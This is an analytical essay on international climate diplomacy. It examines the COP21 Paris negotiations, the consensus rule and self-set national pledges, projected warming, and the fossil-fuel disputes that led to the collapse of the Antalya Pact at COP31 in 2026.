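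One dispute was still unresolved when the plenary met in the early hours of Sunday. The European Union wanted governments to start negotiating a new treaty that would bind all countries. India wanted to keep the option of a "legal outcome", which the EU thought vague enough to put a treaty in doubt. At about half past three, the COP president, Maite Nkoana-Mashabane, suspended the session so the EU and India could talk in a "huddle" on the floor. Third World Network reports that other governments, including the United States, soon joined them. They settled on "an agreed outcome with legal force", which met the EU's demand for legal force but did not commit India to a protocol.

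Russia complained that the huddle had kept it from taking part properly. The COP adopted the decision anyway, which gave governments until 2015 to reach an agreement that applied to all of them. The huddle broke the deadlock, but it was an improvised negotiation over a single phrase among the governments that joined in, and it had little in common with an indaba.

### From 939 brackets to none

The Paris conference drew more than 36,000 participants, nearly 23,100 of them government officials, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2015). More than 150 heads of state and government spoke on the first Monday and left the drafting to others. In Copenhagen, by contrast, leaders had arrived at the end and negotiated the text themselves.

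Officials worked on the draft for the first week, starting a day early because the French had persuaded the lead negotiators to skip the usual opening debate on procedure. By Friday 4 December they had two versions, one that compiled every government's proposals and one that added "bridging" language, or compromise wording suggested by the people running the discussions. The parties chose the second version. A negotiator told Walker and Biedenkopf (*Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, 2020) that parties to the climate talks would usually have rejected it.

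The draft that ministers received the next day included a 21-page agreement and a 22-page accompanying decision. According to *Tracing the twists and turns of COP21 treaty-in-the-making*, Reuters counted 939 brackets marking disputed wording.

Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister and COP president, then set up and chaired the Comité de Paris, a negotiating committee open to every party. Its meetings were shown on screens around the site. No part of the draft would count as agreed until all of it was, as in the WTO's single undertaking.

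The Comité was too large to draft anything, so Fabius asked ministers and senior negotiators to lead indabas on particular subjects and report back to the Comité. The Bulletin names 17 of these facilitators. Most worked in pairs, typically one from a rich country and one from a developing country. For example, Germany and Gabon handled financial and other support, and Singapore and Brazil handled the division of duties between rich and poor countries.

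Some facilitators came from governments that had caused trouble for earlier conference presidents. Claudia Salerno of Venezuela, who had banged her nameplate in Copenhagen until her hand bled, led the talks on the preamble. René Orellana of Bolivia co-led the talks on adaptation and the damage caused by climate change. Several of Walker and Biedenkopf's interviewees praised these appointments, and one called them a "stroke of genius". Facilitators have to look for wording that others can accept, and it is harder to block an agreement while doing that.

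In an indaba, each government was supposed to state its red lines (the limits it would not cross) and then suggest a solution, according to Quartz's *This simple negotiation tactic brought 195 countries to consensus*. The facilitators held these meetings from 6 to 8 December. The presidency then issued three more drafts.

| Draft | Brackets | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December | 939 | Indabas led by ministers |
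| 9 December, 3 p.m. | 366 or 367 | Two parallel meetings through the night |
| 10 December, 9 p.m. | 50 | "Indaba of solutions", then a day of private talks |
| 12 December, early afternoon | None | Adoption at 7.26 p.m. |

The bracket counts come from different people and are only roughly comparable. Forest Trends' *EM LiveBlog* (2015) quotes a campaigner whose count had fallen from 1,609 to 366 by 9 December. The number of brackets is also a poor measure of how hard the remaining disputes are. In *COP21*, Yeo (2015) found that many of the last 50 were in the section on finance, and that the options on loss and damage had multiplied.

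On the night of 9 December, Fabius led an indaba on finance, ambition and the division of duties while a parallel meeting covered the other subjects, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 9 December 2015* (2015). *New revised text for Paris outcome to be issued*, by Raman and Hilary, reports that consultations that night ran from midnight to five in the morning and excluded observers.

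The following night's "indaba of solutions" began at 11:30 p.m. BusinessEurope's *One looooong indaba away from the final agreement* (2015) reports that delegates were to offer only compromises and make no more long statements. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights for Friday, 11 December 2015* (2015) describes how Fabius's team sent governments that could not agree off to consult and report back in 30 to 45 minutes. The governments that disagreed therefore had to find the wording themselves, with little time to consult their capitals or restate their positions.

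### "Shall" and "should"

Fabius presented the final text on Saturday 12 December as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. According to Walker and Biedenkopf, delegates gave it a ten-minute standing ovation before they had read it. American officials then found that they could not accept the word "shall" in Article 4.4, which stated that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by setting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, while developing countries "should" continue enhancing their efforts. "Shall" would have made the developed countries' targets a legal duty, and the Obama administration believed it would then need approval from a hostile Senate.

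John Kerry, the US secretary of state, told Fabius that the United States would not support the agreement unless the word changed. Many developing countries wanted to keep it. Harvard Law School's *Architect of the breakthrough* reports that the dispute lasted 90 minutes, during which Kerry and his chief negotiator, Todd Stern, went from one delegation to another. Friedman (2015), in *How the world solved the ‘shall’ crisis*, describes two huddles on the plenary floor, one of them between Kerry and China's lead negotiator, Xie Zhenhua. A senior EU official told King (2015) that the Chinese team had resolved the matter.

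The French and the UN secretariat treated "shall" as a typing error. An official read out a list of technical corrections, including the change to "should", and Fabius brought down the gavel before giving Nicaragua the floor. If he had treated the change as substantive, other governments could have asked for changes of their own. African countries, for instance, still wanted special recognition of their vulnerability.

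Not everyone believed the explanation. The lead envoy of the Democratic Republic of the Congo told King that "nobody's buying that", and Malaysia's envoy insisted that negotiators had discussed the word late the night before. Stern said the word had never been under negotiation. Earlier drafts used "should", which supports him, and a senior UN climate official, Richard Kinley, apologised to delegates for errors by colleagues who "had not slept for days", according to The Hill's *Climate deal delayed by possible typo*. The change was probably a mistake, but the last talks were private, so outsiders cannot rule out that someone made it on purpose. Either way, the United States had an effective veto at a point when most governments could only accept the text or wreck the conference.

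### What the indabas contributed

In the 31 interviews for Walker and Biedenkopf's study, the participants in the talks who discussed the indaba did not think it had produced substantial progress, although Quartz credits it with bringing 195 countries to consensus. They saw it as a courtesy to South Africa, whose diplomat led the main group of developing countries and was taking a very hard line. The courtesy may have been useful, because she later helped persuade Nicaragua to hold its objection until after the adoption. The Durban talks are also evidence against Quartz's claim, because ministers there met in indabas and made little progress until a smaller group took over.

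Walker and Biedenkopf give more weight to trust in the chair. In Copenhagen, the Danish hosts consulted a few governments in secret before the conference, and a newspaper published their draft on its second day. When they offered a compromise text a week later, governments refused to look at it. One experienced negotiator thought it was "a good balance and a realistic scenario", but nobody trusted the Danes any more. In Paris, the French also spent the last two days negotiating in small closed meetings and did not share the results. Interviewees still described the process as transparent, apparently because the French had spent the previous year building relationships and the previous week working in the open.

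*How France Delivered COP21* (Tørstad 2026) describes how the French met every delegation in short sessions throughout the conference, mainly to listen, while regional experts kept track of each country's red lines. Blocs chose their own representatives for informal meetings, whereas the Danes had picked the participants themselves at the 2009 Copenhagen conference. Governments could then recognise their own wording in the drafts.

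The Earth Negotiations Bulletin goes further, arguing that the French never produced a text of their own, so nobody could simply reject one. This is hard to reconcile with Walker and Biedenkopf's account, in which the French wrote the final version and chose the more ambitious of two options whenever they could. The two accounts are compatible if delegates cared less about who wrote the draft than about whether it included their own proposals.

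People tend to speak well of a chair after a success, which may have biased the interviews. But governments rejected the Danish text before the Copenhagen conference failed, so at least some of the distrust of the hosts predated the failure.

In other explanations, the French role matters less. The United States and China had issued a joint announcement on climate change in November 2014, and its wording on "different national circumstances" went into the Paris Agreement. That wording eased the old dispute over what each country was obliged to do. Even Tørstad, who credits the French process, advises future hosts to settle differences between the major powers before the conference opens.

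Coalition politics also mattered. The Marshall Islands had brought together a group of about 15 ministers from rich and poor countries, which grew into the High-Ambition Coalition and eventually represented up to 100 countries. The coalition called for a clear long-term goal and a review every five years, and the agreement includes both. Some delegates told the Bulletin that the coalition's show of unity had marginalised the governments outside it.

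In *Conference Diplomacy*, Brun (2016) describes a bargain behind the temperature goal. He was a Norwegian negotiator, and his minister and Saint Lucia's brokered the talks on ambition. Small island states and the least developed countries wanted to limit warming to 1.5°C, which several rich countries and oil producers opposed. The United States and other rich countries accepted 1.5°C as an aspiration in exchange for text stating that its provisions on loss and damage created no liability or right to compensation. Trade negotiators use the same kind of issue linkage. Brun found closed night sessions helpful because only the governments that cared most stayed, and because nobody wanted to be blamed for failure as the deadline approached.

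He attributes the wide participation mainly to a decision in Warsaw two years earlier to let each country set its own target. By the opening of the Paris conference, 186 of the 196 parties had announced one. Ministers therefore never had to negotiate how much each country should cut, which was the question most likely to divide them.

The Copenhagen Accord also had this design and the agreement of the great powers, but the COP only took note of it, so these cannot have been enough to get the Paris text adopted. Better chairing is the most plausible reason the Paris text passed, although the Americans and Chinese had also reached their understanding a year ahead, rather than on the last night as in Copenhagen. Chairing explains less about what governments were willing to promise. Even a well-run conference could not have got binding emission cuts past the US Senate, as the dispute over "shall"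 made clear.

### Talanoa and mutirão

Later presidencies borrowed from their own traditions. Fiji, which presided over the COP in 2017, organised the Talanoa Dialogue of 2018, named after a Pacific practice of telling stories to build understanding without assigning blame. Governments, companies and campaigners answered three questions about climate action: where are we, where do we want to go, and how do we get there? The dialogue was a stocktake, so participants did not have to agree on a text. They had less at stake than in an indaba and could speak more frankly. The COP in Katowice took note of the outcome and invited governments to consider it when preparing their next climate plans.

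Mutirão is a Portuguese word with Indigenous roots for a community's joint work on a shared task. At COP30 in Belém in 2025, Brazil used it for both a worldwide campaign for climate action and the presidency's intensive consultations on the hardest subjects, including finance and trade measures. Like the Paris indabas, these consultations had to produce an agreed text. The resulting "Global Mutirão" decision passed without objection, but it left out the plan for moving away from fossil fuels that Colombia and many other governments wanted.

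## How the consensus rule shaped the Paris Agreement's national pledges

Under the Paris Agreement, each state sets its own target, and all states report on and review progress together. Diplomats call this design pledge and review. The consensus rule does not by itself explain the design, because governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol under the same rule in 1997, and that treaty set targets internationally. The rule does make it hard to impose a target on a state, since that state can block the text.

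### What the agreement makes binding

Under Article 4 of the *Paris Agreement*, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" nationally determined contributions (NDCs), the climate plans that countries write for themselves. Each party must submit a new plan every five years and pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" it. A government therefore breaches the agreement if it submits no plan, but not if it tries to reach its target and misses. Each plan "will" go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but the country decides how high that is.

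Article 13 requires every party to report regularly, providing an inventory of its emissions and the information others need to track its progress. Experts review the reports, and the party then discusses its progress with other governments. The experts check whether the party is carrying out its plan, but they are not asked to judge whether its target is high enough. The process must be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive", with flexibility for developing countries that need it.

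Under Article 14, the parties assess their collective progress every five years in a global stocktake, which they first did in 2023. The results are supposed to inform the next round of NDCs. Article 15 sets up an expert committee to promote compliance, but the committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so it cannot penalise a country for missing its target.

The agreement legally binds countries to its procedures but not to their targets. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016) note that the "aim" wording resembles a passage in the 1992 climate convention that had no effect. They also complain that Article 13 "elevates vagueness to an art form" because it left the detailed reporting rules to a later decision.

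### The contrast with Kyoto

At Kyoto, negotiators bargained over how much each developed country would cut its emissions below 1990 levels by 2012. The United States agreed to a 7 per cent cut. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

| | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the targets | The parties, by negotiation | Each party for itself |
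| Who needs a target or plan | Developed countries | Every party |
| Are the targets legally binding? | Yes | No |
| Time from adoption to taking effect | More than seven years | Under a year |

Before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate unanimously passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution against any agreement that bound the United States but not the large developing countries. President Clinton accepted the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never submitted it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada ratified it, fell far short of its target and withdrew in 2011 to avoid penalties. Japan, New Zealand and Russia refused a second round of targets.

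Keohane and Oppenheimer attribute what they call the dead end of Kyoto to the consensus rule, targets set from above, and the exemption for developing countries. They treat these as separate problems, which makes it harder to argue that consensus leads countries to set their own targets. The parties had no general voting rule in 1997 either, yet they adopted negotiated targets.

The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement differed in who would have to accept a target. China and India could let the Kyoto text pass because it did not require them to cut anything, and the American delegation could do so knowing that the Senate still had to approve it. In Durban in 2011, governments decided that the next agreement would apply to every country, so every large emitter then had a reason to block a text whose targets it disliked. The consensus rule may therefore explain self-set targets in combination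 with the decision to cover every country, but it cannot explain them alone.

### Why the large emitters wanted to set their own targets

According to the argument from consensus, each major emitter had to set its own target because all of them had to accept the text and none would accept a target set by others. This overstates the resistance, which came mainly from the United States and the large developing countries. The European Union had taken a binding target under Kyoto and wanted binding targets again.

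Milkoreit, in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (2019), attributes the design largely to American domestic politics. President Obama knew that the Senate would not approve a climate treaty. An American president can join some agreements without the Senate's approval, but only if they add no substantial new legal obligations. Binding targets could not meet this condition, but binding procedures could, because they repeated duties that the Senate had approved in 1992 or matched existing American law. This constraint explains the agreement's different treatment of targets and procedures much better than the consensus rule does.

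China, along with Brazil, South Africa and India, wanted to avoid costly legal obligations to cut emissions. The American and Chinese governments showed in their 2014 joint announcement which kind of agreement they would support. Milkoreit thinks a text that contradicted their position was hardly conceivable after that.

She calls the countries whose cooperation was essential a "k-group", the smallest group that can achieve enough together for each member to benefit. In 2015, China produced about 25 per cent of global emissions, the United States 13, the EU 10 and India 7, about 55 per cent in total. An effective agreement needed most of these countries whatever the voting rule, while Tuvalu's consent mattered only because of the consensus rule.

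A third explanation is that governments copied the design of the Copenhagen Accord. The consensus rule kept the COP from adopting the Accord in 2009, so the rule at first delayed the design it is said to have produced. But the Accord was not a fully independent cause, because the United States and the large developing countries had drafted it to suit interests they still had in 2015.

The EU also had a veto, but it gave up its demand for binding targets, presumably because it preferred a weak agreement to another failure. A veto is most useful to a government that can accept having no agreement.

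### Would a vote have changed the result?

If the parties had adopted the two-thirds voting rule that they have left in brackets, as not agreed, since 1995, and had applied it to new treaties, they could have passed a treaty with binding targets over the objections of China, India and the United States. With all 198 parties voting, 132 votes would have been enough. Those three countries could then have refused to join, as the United States had refused to join the Kyoto Protocol.

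The Paris Agreement was to take effect once at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55 per cent of emissions, had joined. By Milkoreit's figures, China, India and the United States produced 45 per cent of emissions. If all three had stayed out of a stricter treaty with the same threshold, it would have needed practically every other country to join. If Russia, with 5 per cent, had also stayed out, the treaty could not have taken effect. The majority could have set a lower threshold, but the treaty would then have covered too little of the world's emissions to achieve much.

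Even under majority voting, the parties might not have adopted targets for every country. Most parties are developing countries, and many of them had long insisted that rich countries should act first. They might well have voted for an agreement closer to the Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions targets only for industrialized countries.

Voting could matter more if a treaty punished countries that stayed out. The threat of trade sanctions backed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. States that expect to be punished can block such a clause under a consensus rule but not under a majority rule. But Keohane and Oppenheimer point out that the ozone threats worked because few countries were likely to break the rules and sanctions against them cost little. Restricting trade with China or the United States would have been far more expensive. A majority of small states could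 have voted for such sanctions but would have needed large economies to carry them out.

Falkner, a scholar of international relations, defends the agreement by arguing that nobody can force the major powers into drastic cuts. If he is right, the agreement needed their consent because they are powerful, and voting would not have changed that. The consensus rule probably made it more likely that countries would set their own targets, but negotiators who wanted both China and the United States to join would have needed a similar design under majority voting.

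### Who has joined, and who is late

Self-set targets have a practical advantage in a body that cannot vote, because a country can raise its own target at any time and no other government can block it. The parties still need consensus for their joint decisions, since Article 16 applies the COP's rules of procedure to the Paris Agreement.

Almost every state has submitted a national pledge, known as an NDC. The IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* counts 194 parties that had submitted at least one before the latest round. New pledges, most with targets for 2035, were due in February 2025, but only 64 parties had submitted or announced one by that September, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*. The IEA counted more than 130 by late March 2026.

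At COP31 in Antalya, the draft cover decision, the overarching political text that the parties failed to adopt, said that 163 parties had submitted plans by 9 November (UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026)). That is consistent with the climate secretariat's survey, which covered 154 plans received by August (Hürriyet Daily News, *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*). About 30 parties had still not submitted a plan 21 months after the deadline.

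The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026. Milkoreit found its first withdrawal surprising, because the agreement demands so little that a government could remain a party and do nothing without consequences. Other governments had secured American consent in 2015 by accepting a design that met the main American demands, but that design did not keep the United States in the agreement.

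### How far expected warming has fallen

The COP31 draft also credited governments with "significant collective progress". It cited a fall in expected warming from more than 4°C, "according to some projections" made before the Paris Agreement, to around 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their plans. The 2.6°C figure matches the 2026 assessment by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's independent *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives the same number. The table adds UNEP's two previous estimates, from its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025).

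| Assessment | Warming this century under current policies | Warming if countries carry out their NDCs |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.5–2.8°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |

Small year-to-year changes in projected warming mean little. UNEP attributed part of the 2025 drop to changes in its methods, and Climate Action Tracker estimates that losing the American targets adds only 0.06–0.07°C.

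The starting figure of 4°C is less certain. Taylor (2026), in *Reflections on COP30 and a Look Towards COP31*, puts expected warming without the agreement at just below 4°C. In a message to governments, Simon Stiell, head of the climate secretariat, compared the pledges with an earlier projection that emissions would rise by 20 to 48 per cent by 2035. That range came from three scenarios with little or no climate policy, so it makes progress look larger than a more moderate baseline would.

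The agreement does not account for the whole fall either. According to UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, while fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years ago. The summary also reports evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Governments might have adopted some of those policies without the agreement, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the Paris conference had failed.

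The plans remain far from the temperature goal. UNEP now considers a substantial overshoot of 1.5°C unavoidable. On its most ambitious remaining path, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), that path requires emissions to fall 45 per cent below their 2025 level by 2035, but the current plans would cut them by only 11 to 15 per cent. Even to stay below 2°C, countries would have to cut another 6 billion tonnes a year by 2035, about a tenth of present emissions.

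The climate secretariat's survey gives a worse outlook, with emissions falling 6 per cent from 2019 levels by 2035, or 9 per cent if countries also meet their conditional targets. In his message a year earlier, Stiell had estimated a cut of about 12 per cent, before the secretariat removed the United States from the calculation and replaced its guesses about missing plans with the actual plans.

Successive rounds of pledges were supposed to close this gap. The IEA finds that the new NDCs imply no faster yearly emissions cuts than the previous ones, and Climate Action Tracker concludes that the 2035 round did not meaningfully improve the outlook.

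### Free riding and the conditions for success

Keohane and Oppenheimer cite the economist Scott Barrett's work on environmental treaties for the idea that climate change resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each country does better by leaving emissions cuts to others. Suppose each of ten equal countries can make a cut that costs it 10 and benefits every country, including itself, by 3. If all ten make the cut, each has a net gain of 20. But a country that does nothing while the other nine act gains 27, so each has a reason to stay out.

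Barrett argues that a treaty has to be self-enforcing because there is no world government to enforce it. Keohane and Oppenheimer, drawing on later work based on his, define a self-enforcing treaty as one in which no member can gain by withdrawing or failing to comply, even without outside enforcement. The Paris Agreement makes compliance easy by leaving the targets non-binding, but countries still have a reason to set low ones.

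*A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations* adds evidence from 40 years of laboratory experiments on this kind of problem. Players typically start by cooperating about half as much as would be best for the group. Cooperation then falls to practically nothing as they see what the others contribute and pledge again.

Defenders of the agreement can reply that governments, unlike players in a laboratory, have voters and gain from cleaner air and new industries whatever other countries do. If cheaper solar power reduces the cost in the example from 10 to 2, each country gains by making the cut alone, so free riding is no longer a problem. Keohane and Oppenheimer add that a government can fit a self-set plan to its domestic politics, which makes the plan easier to carry out than a target negotiated abroad. Falkner sees the reviews and repeated pledges as a chance for more durable cooperation,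 though he doubts that governments will follow through without pressure.

Pledges since 2015 have neither spiralled upwards nor collapsed as they do in the experiments. Climate Action Tracker says climate action has essentially stalled for five years, with progress in some countries cancelled out by retreats in others.

Keohane and Oppenheimer thought the agreement would work only if governments expected one another to raise their pledges regularly and could see who was failing to keep them. Rich countries would have to pay for emissions cuts at home and help poorer countries with money and technology. Above all, campaigners and voters would have to use the agreement to press their own governments, and accept the cost of stronger policies. The most committed countries might even have to punish the others.

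Some of this has happened. The COP31 draft records that rich countries exceeded their goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance each year from 2022 to 2024, and that the reporting system is fully operating, although some parties had not submitted their first report. The larger increases in pledges have not followed. Keohane and Oppenheimer had warned that some developing countries might pretend to fight climate change while rich ones pretended to pay them for it. Judging by the finance figures and the growth of clean energy, the world seems to have done somewhat better than that.

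## Whether consensus holds climate decisions to the least willing state's level

Countries set their own targets under the Paris Agreement, but they still decide together what to say about fossil fuels, which cause most of the warming. Their disputes over that wording since 2021 are a test of Underdal's claim that joint measures go no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept.

When a text passes by consensus, no state present has objected, so it was acceptable to all of them at least in that sense. If we infer each state's limit from the result, the claim that consensus holds climate decisions to the least willing state's level will always hold. We can test it only against what a state made clear beforehand that it would refuse, and the claim fails if the state then lets that pass.

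### From "phasedown" to "transitioning away"

The Glasgow conference of 2021 produced the first cover decision to mention fossil fuels, according to Tavera and Parra's *El fracaso de Antalya* (2026). An early draft called on governments to speed up the phase-out of coal and fossil fuel subsidies. A later version limited this to "unabated" coal power, meaning plants that do not capture their emissions, and "inefficient" subsidies. At the closing meeting, India, with China's support, got "phase-out" of coal power changed to "phasedown". Switzerland and several island states protested but let the text pass. This fits Underdal's claim, since negotiators weakened the wording to what India would accept.

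The 2023 Dubai conference fits less well with the idea that consensus holds decisions to the least willing state's level. Many governments wanted a phase-out of all fossil fuels. During the talks, OPEC's secretary general, Haitham Al Ghais, wrote to its members urging them to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels rather than emissions. The conference then adopted a decision calling on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", and no OPEC member objected.

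Two years later in Belém, more than 80 countries joined a call for a roadmap for that transition, according to C2ES, an American climate policy institute. One draft contained three options for including the roadmap, but later drafts dropped them all. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions* reports that negotiators understood that Saudi Arabia, Russia and others would not accept the roadmap. Brazil promised to write one itself, outside the negotiated decision.

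| Conference | What the more ambitious states wanted | What the parties adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, 2021 | Phase-out of coal power | "Phasedown" of unabated coal power |
| Dubai, 2023 | Phase-out of all fossil fuels | "Transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" |
| Belém, 2025 | A roadmap for the transition | A decision without a roadmap |
| Antalya, 2026 | At least a clear reference to fossil fuels | No cover decision |

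### Why Dubai went further

One possible explanation is that the Dubai wording committed nobody to much. Transitioning away from fossil fuels is one item in a list of global efforts to which countries should contribute "in a nationally determined manner". The list also includes carbon capture, and another paragraph accepts a role for "transitional fuels", which usually means natural gas. An oil exporter could let the decision pass and keep drilling. The decision's obligations may therefore not have gone beyond what the least willing state would accept.

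But if the words did oil exporters no harm, it is hard to see why they resisted repeating them three years later. By then they may have learned that other governments would treat the phrase as a promise and ask for a plan to carry it out.

A second explanation is that a failure in Dubai would have been unusually damaging for them. The host, the United Arab Emirates, was an OPEC member, and the COP president ran its state oil company. If the talks had collapsed over fossil fuels, the blame would have fallen on a close partner of Saudi Arabia. The United States and China had also agreed a month earlier to speed up the replacement of coal, oil and gas in power generation. Underdal's law assumes that states judge a measure purely on its merits, but here they also had to consider the consequences of a failed summit.

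By 2026 these pressures had weakened. The United States sent no delegation to Antalya, and a regional war had hit Saudi Arabia's oil exports and its newer industries. Muser Press' *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund forecast that the Saudi economy would shrink by 3.3 per cent that year. Oil supplied 52 per cent of the government's income in the first nine months. Anna Jacobs, a security analyst quoted in the article, said she was not surprised that the Saudis resisted harder than before.

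This second explanation accounts for the change between 2023 and 2026, which the first alone does not. Both are inferences from circumstances, because we don't know what the Saudi government would have done in Dubai if another country had been the host. Still, what the least willing state will accept evidently changes, and the limit its negotiators state may not be the real one.

### The collapse of the Antalya Pact

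At COP31, Türkiye's environment minister, Murat Kurum, presided and Australia's Chris Bowen led the negotiations. In October they announced that they would propose a cover decision, the Antalya Pact, although the agenda did not require one.

Tavera and Parra describe how a pact that was meant to be short grew to 98 paragraphs. The presidency consulted every negotiating group, and each asked for its own priorities. Uruguay's chief negotiator, María Fernanda Souza, said that governments had put in everything they thought necessary, including many points on which consensus would be very hard to reach. Disputes that negotiators could not settle under other agenda items also ended up in the pact.

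The first draft referred explicitly to the transition away from fossil fuels, but later versions did not. The last version recalled the Dubai agreement without mentioning fossil fuels, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026). That version also included provisions on carbon capture that Saudi Arabia wanted. Small developing countries opposed them because they considered the technology expensive, unproven at scale and likely to prolong oil and gas production.

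*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the Third World Network, gives the fullest account of the last night, based on unnamed sources. Governments had seen no new texts since Thursday 19 November. On Saturday evening the European Union, some island states and some of the poorest countries told the presidency that they would reject any outcome without the roadmap. Negotiators from the Arab Group, from the Like-Minded Developing Countries (a bloc that includes China, India and Saudi Arabia), and from among the island states and poorest countries then went to see the Australians. Some of them said they could not join a consensus on a text that contained voluntary initiatives, meaning the roadmap.

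Both sides had therefore threatened to block before the last draft came out. When it appeared early on Sunday, it had no roadmap.

The pact had two parts, a short text for the COP and a longer one for the parties to the Paris Agreement. At the closing meeting that afternoon, Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, said on the EU's behalf that the bloc and its members "object to this cover decision in both its iterations", according to Associated Press' *In their own words* (2026). The United Kingdom and Panama also rejected the pact. Vanuatu could not accept wording that it saw as treating warming above 1.5°C as normal without a credible way back below it, according to Reuters' *COP31 climate talks see no consensus as EU, others reject deal* (2026).

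Kurum ruled out any further draft and closed the conference at 7.33 p.m. on 22 November, almost 50 hours late. He did not try to declare a consensus over these objections, as Espinosa had done over Bolivia's in Cancún. No COP had run so long, and none since Copenhagen had ended without a political agreement.

The failure did not block the other decisions, as it would have under a single undertaking. The presidency counted 36 agenda items on which countries agreed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. These include rules for a two-year programme on climate finance and a three-year extension of the talks on helping workers through the energy transition. Tavera and Parra count only about ten technical decisions and say nearly all of them leave the hard parts for 2027. The parties also failed to agree on the work programme for cutting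 emissions, on guidance for national climate plans, and on the old agenda item about how the convention makes decisions. Under the draft rules, those three items pass automatically to the next conference.

### Who counts as the blocker

O'Brien said that "some oil states" had hijacked the conference. Negotiators from five regions said that Saudi officials had regular access to the two presidents, which gave them disproportionate influence (Volcovici and McFarlane, 2026, *Saudi Arabia's influence loomed large over failed COP31 deal*). One negotiator from a small island state complained that the presidents kept cancelling a promised meeting. The Turkish presidency denied giving anyone preferential treatment. The EU considered the pact a step backwards from what every government had accepted in Dubai. It also believed that accepting the text would have put the Paris Agreement at risk (The Brussels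 Times, 2026, *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels*).

Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU for the pact's failure. They say many developing countries were willing to adopt it even though it offered them too little on climate finance and did not deal with the EU's carbon charge on imports. They argue that the text already leaned towards the EU's priorities on cutting emissions, and that the EU wrecked it by making one more demand. Nepal, which depends on outside finance to adapt to climate change, told the meeting that it was bad for all parties to go home without a cover decision.

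OPEC took a similar position. Oil producers "were not the Parties that walked out", Al Ghais wrote in a blog post quoted in Reuters' *OPEC blames EU for COP31 collapse* (2026). He accused the EU of hypocrisy for delaying its methane rules for oil and gas importers until 2029. A developing-country negotiator complained to the presidency that the EU was turning to Africa for gas while calling for an end to fossil fuels.

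The two sides also disagree about how many countries support each position. allAfrica counted more than 130 members in the inter-governmental coalition for reaffirming the Dubai agreement. Chatterjee and Kung reply that the groups opposed to the roadmap include more than 100 developing countries. There are 198 parties, so if both counts are right, at least 30 must be on both lists. This may partly be because a government could repeat the Dubai wording and still refuse a roadmap. Group positions can also hide disagreement among members. One negotiator warned the presidency not to assume that a group backed the roadmap because some of its members did, and the same caution applies to groups that opposed it.

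In a third version, sources in the presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier COP decisions, and that the EU then objected over trade provisions. If this is true, the two sides were closer than their speeches implied. But the reference may have been only the indirect mention of Dubai in the last draft, and the presidency had reason to show that it had nearly succeeded. Kurum himself later named the EU's focus on fossil fuels and the disputes over finance as the main obstacles.

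Everyone agrees that the EU and its allies refused the last draft. Whether they count as the blockers depends on which starting point is used to judge them, as it did for Brazil in Yaoundé.

| Starting point | Who prevented agreement |
|---|---|
| The presidency's last draft | The EU, the UK, Panama, Vanuatu and others |
| The Dubai wording of 2023 | Saudi Arabia and others who would not repeat it |
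| The Belém decision, which had no roadmap | Those who insisted on adding one |

People usually compare the final decision with the last draft because states refuse that draft in public. An objection made in a private meeting a week earlier changes the draft but leaves no record, and the state that made it can later say truthfully that it was ready to join the consensus. In Glasgow, for example, India took the blame for "phasedown", but few people remember who had earlier wanted "unabated" and "inefficient" added.

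In Antalya, Saudi Arabia and its allies blocked a pact that named fossil fuels, and the EU and its allies blocked one that left them out. The EU has the better case if it wanted only the Dubai wording, which the Saudis had already accepted. Its case is weaker if it held out for the roadmap, as Chatterjee and Kung report, because the parties had declined to adopt the roadmap a year earlier. O'Brien complained in the closing meeting about the missing reference to fossil fuels, but we can't tell from that what the EU demanded in private.

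### What the more ambitious side gains by refusing

Refusing a weak draft has worked before. Two days before the end of the Dubai talks, the presidency issued a draft listing measures that countries "could" take, including reducing the production and consumption of fossil fuels. The EU and the small island states rejected it, and the next version called for a transition away from fossil fuels. But there was still time to write another draft, and the oil exporters apparently preferred the stronger text to a failed conference in the Gulf. The island states wanted an even stronger text, but the president declared this version adopted while their delegates were outside the hall.

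Neither condition held in Antalya. The last draft came out on the second day of overtime, when delegates were already leaving, and Saudi Arabia had little to lose if the conference adopted no pact. The EU might have offered money to change some governments' minds, but Tavera and Parra note that it brought no new money. Any sum the EU could afford probably wouldn't have swayed Saudi Arabia, but it might have swayed poorer countries in the groups that opposed the roadmap.

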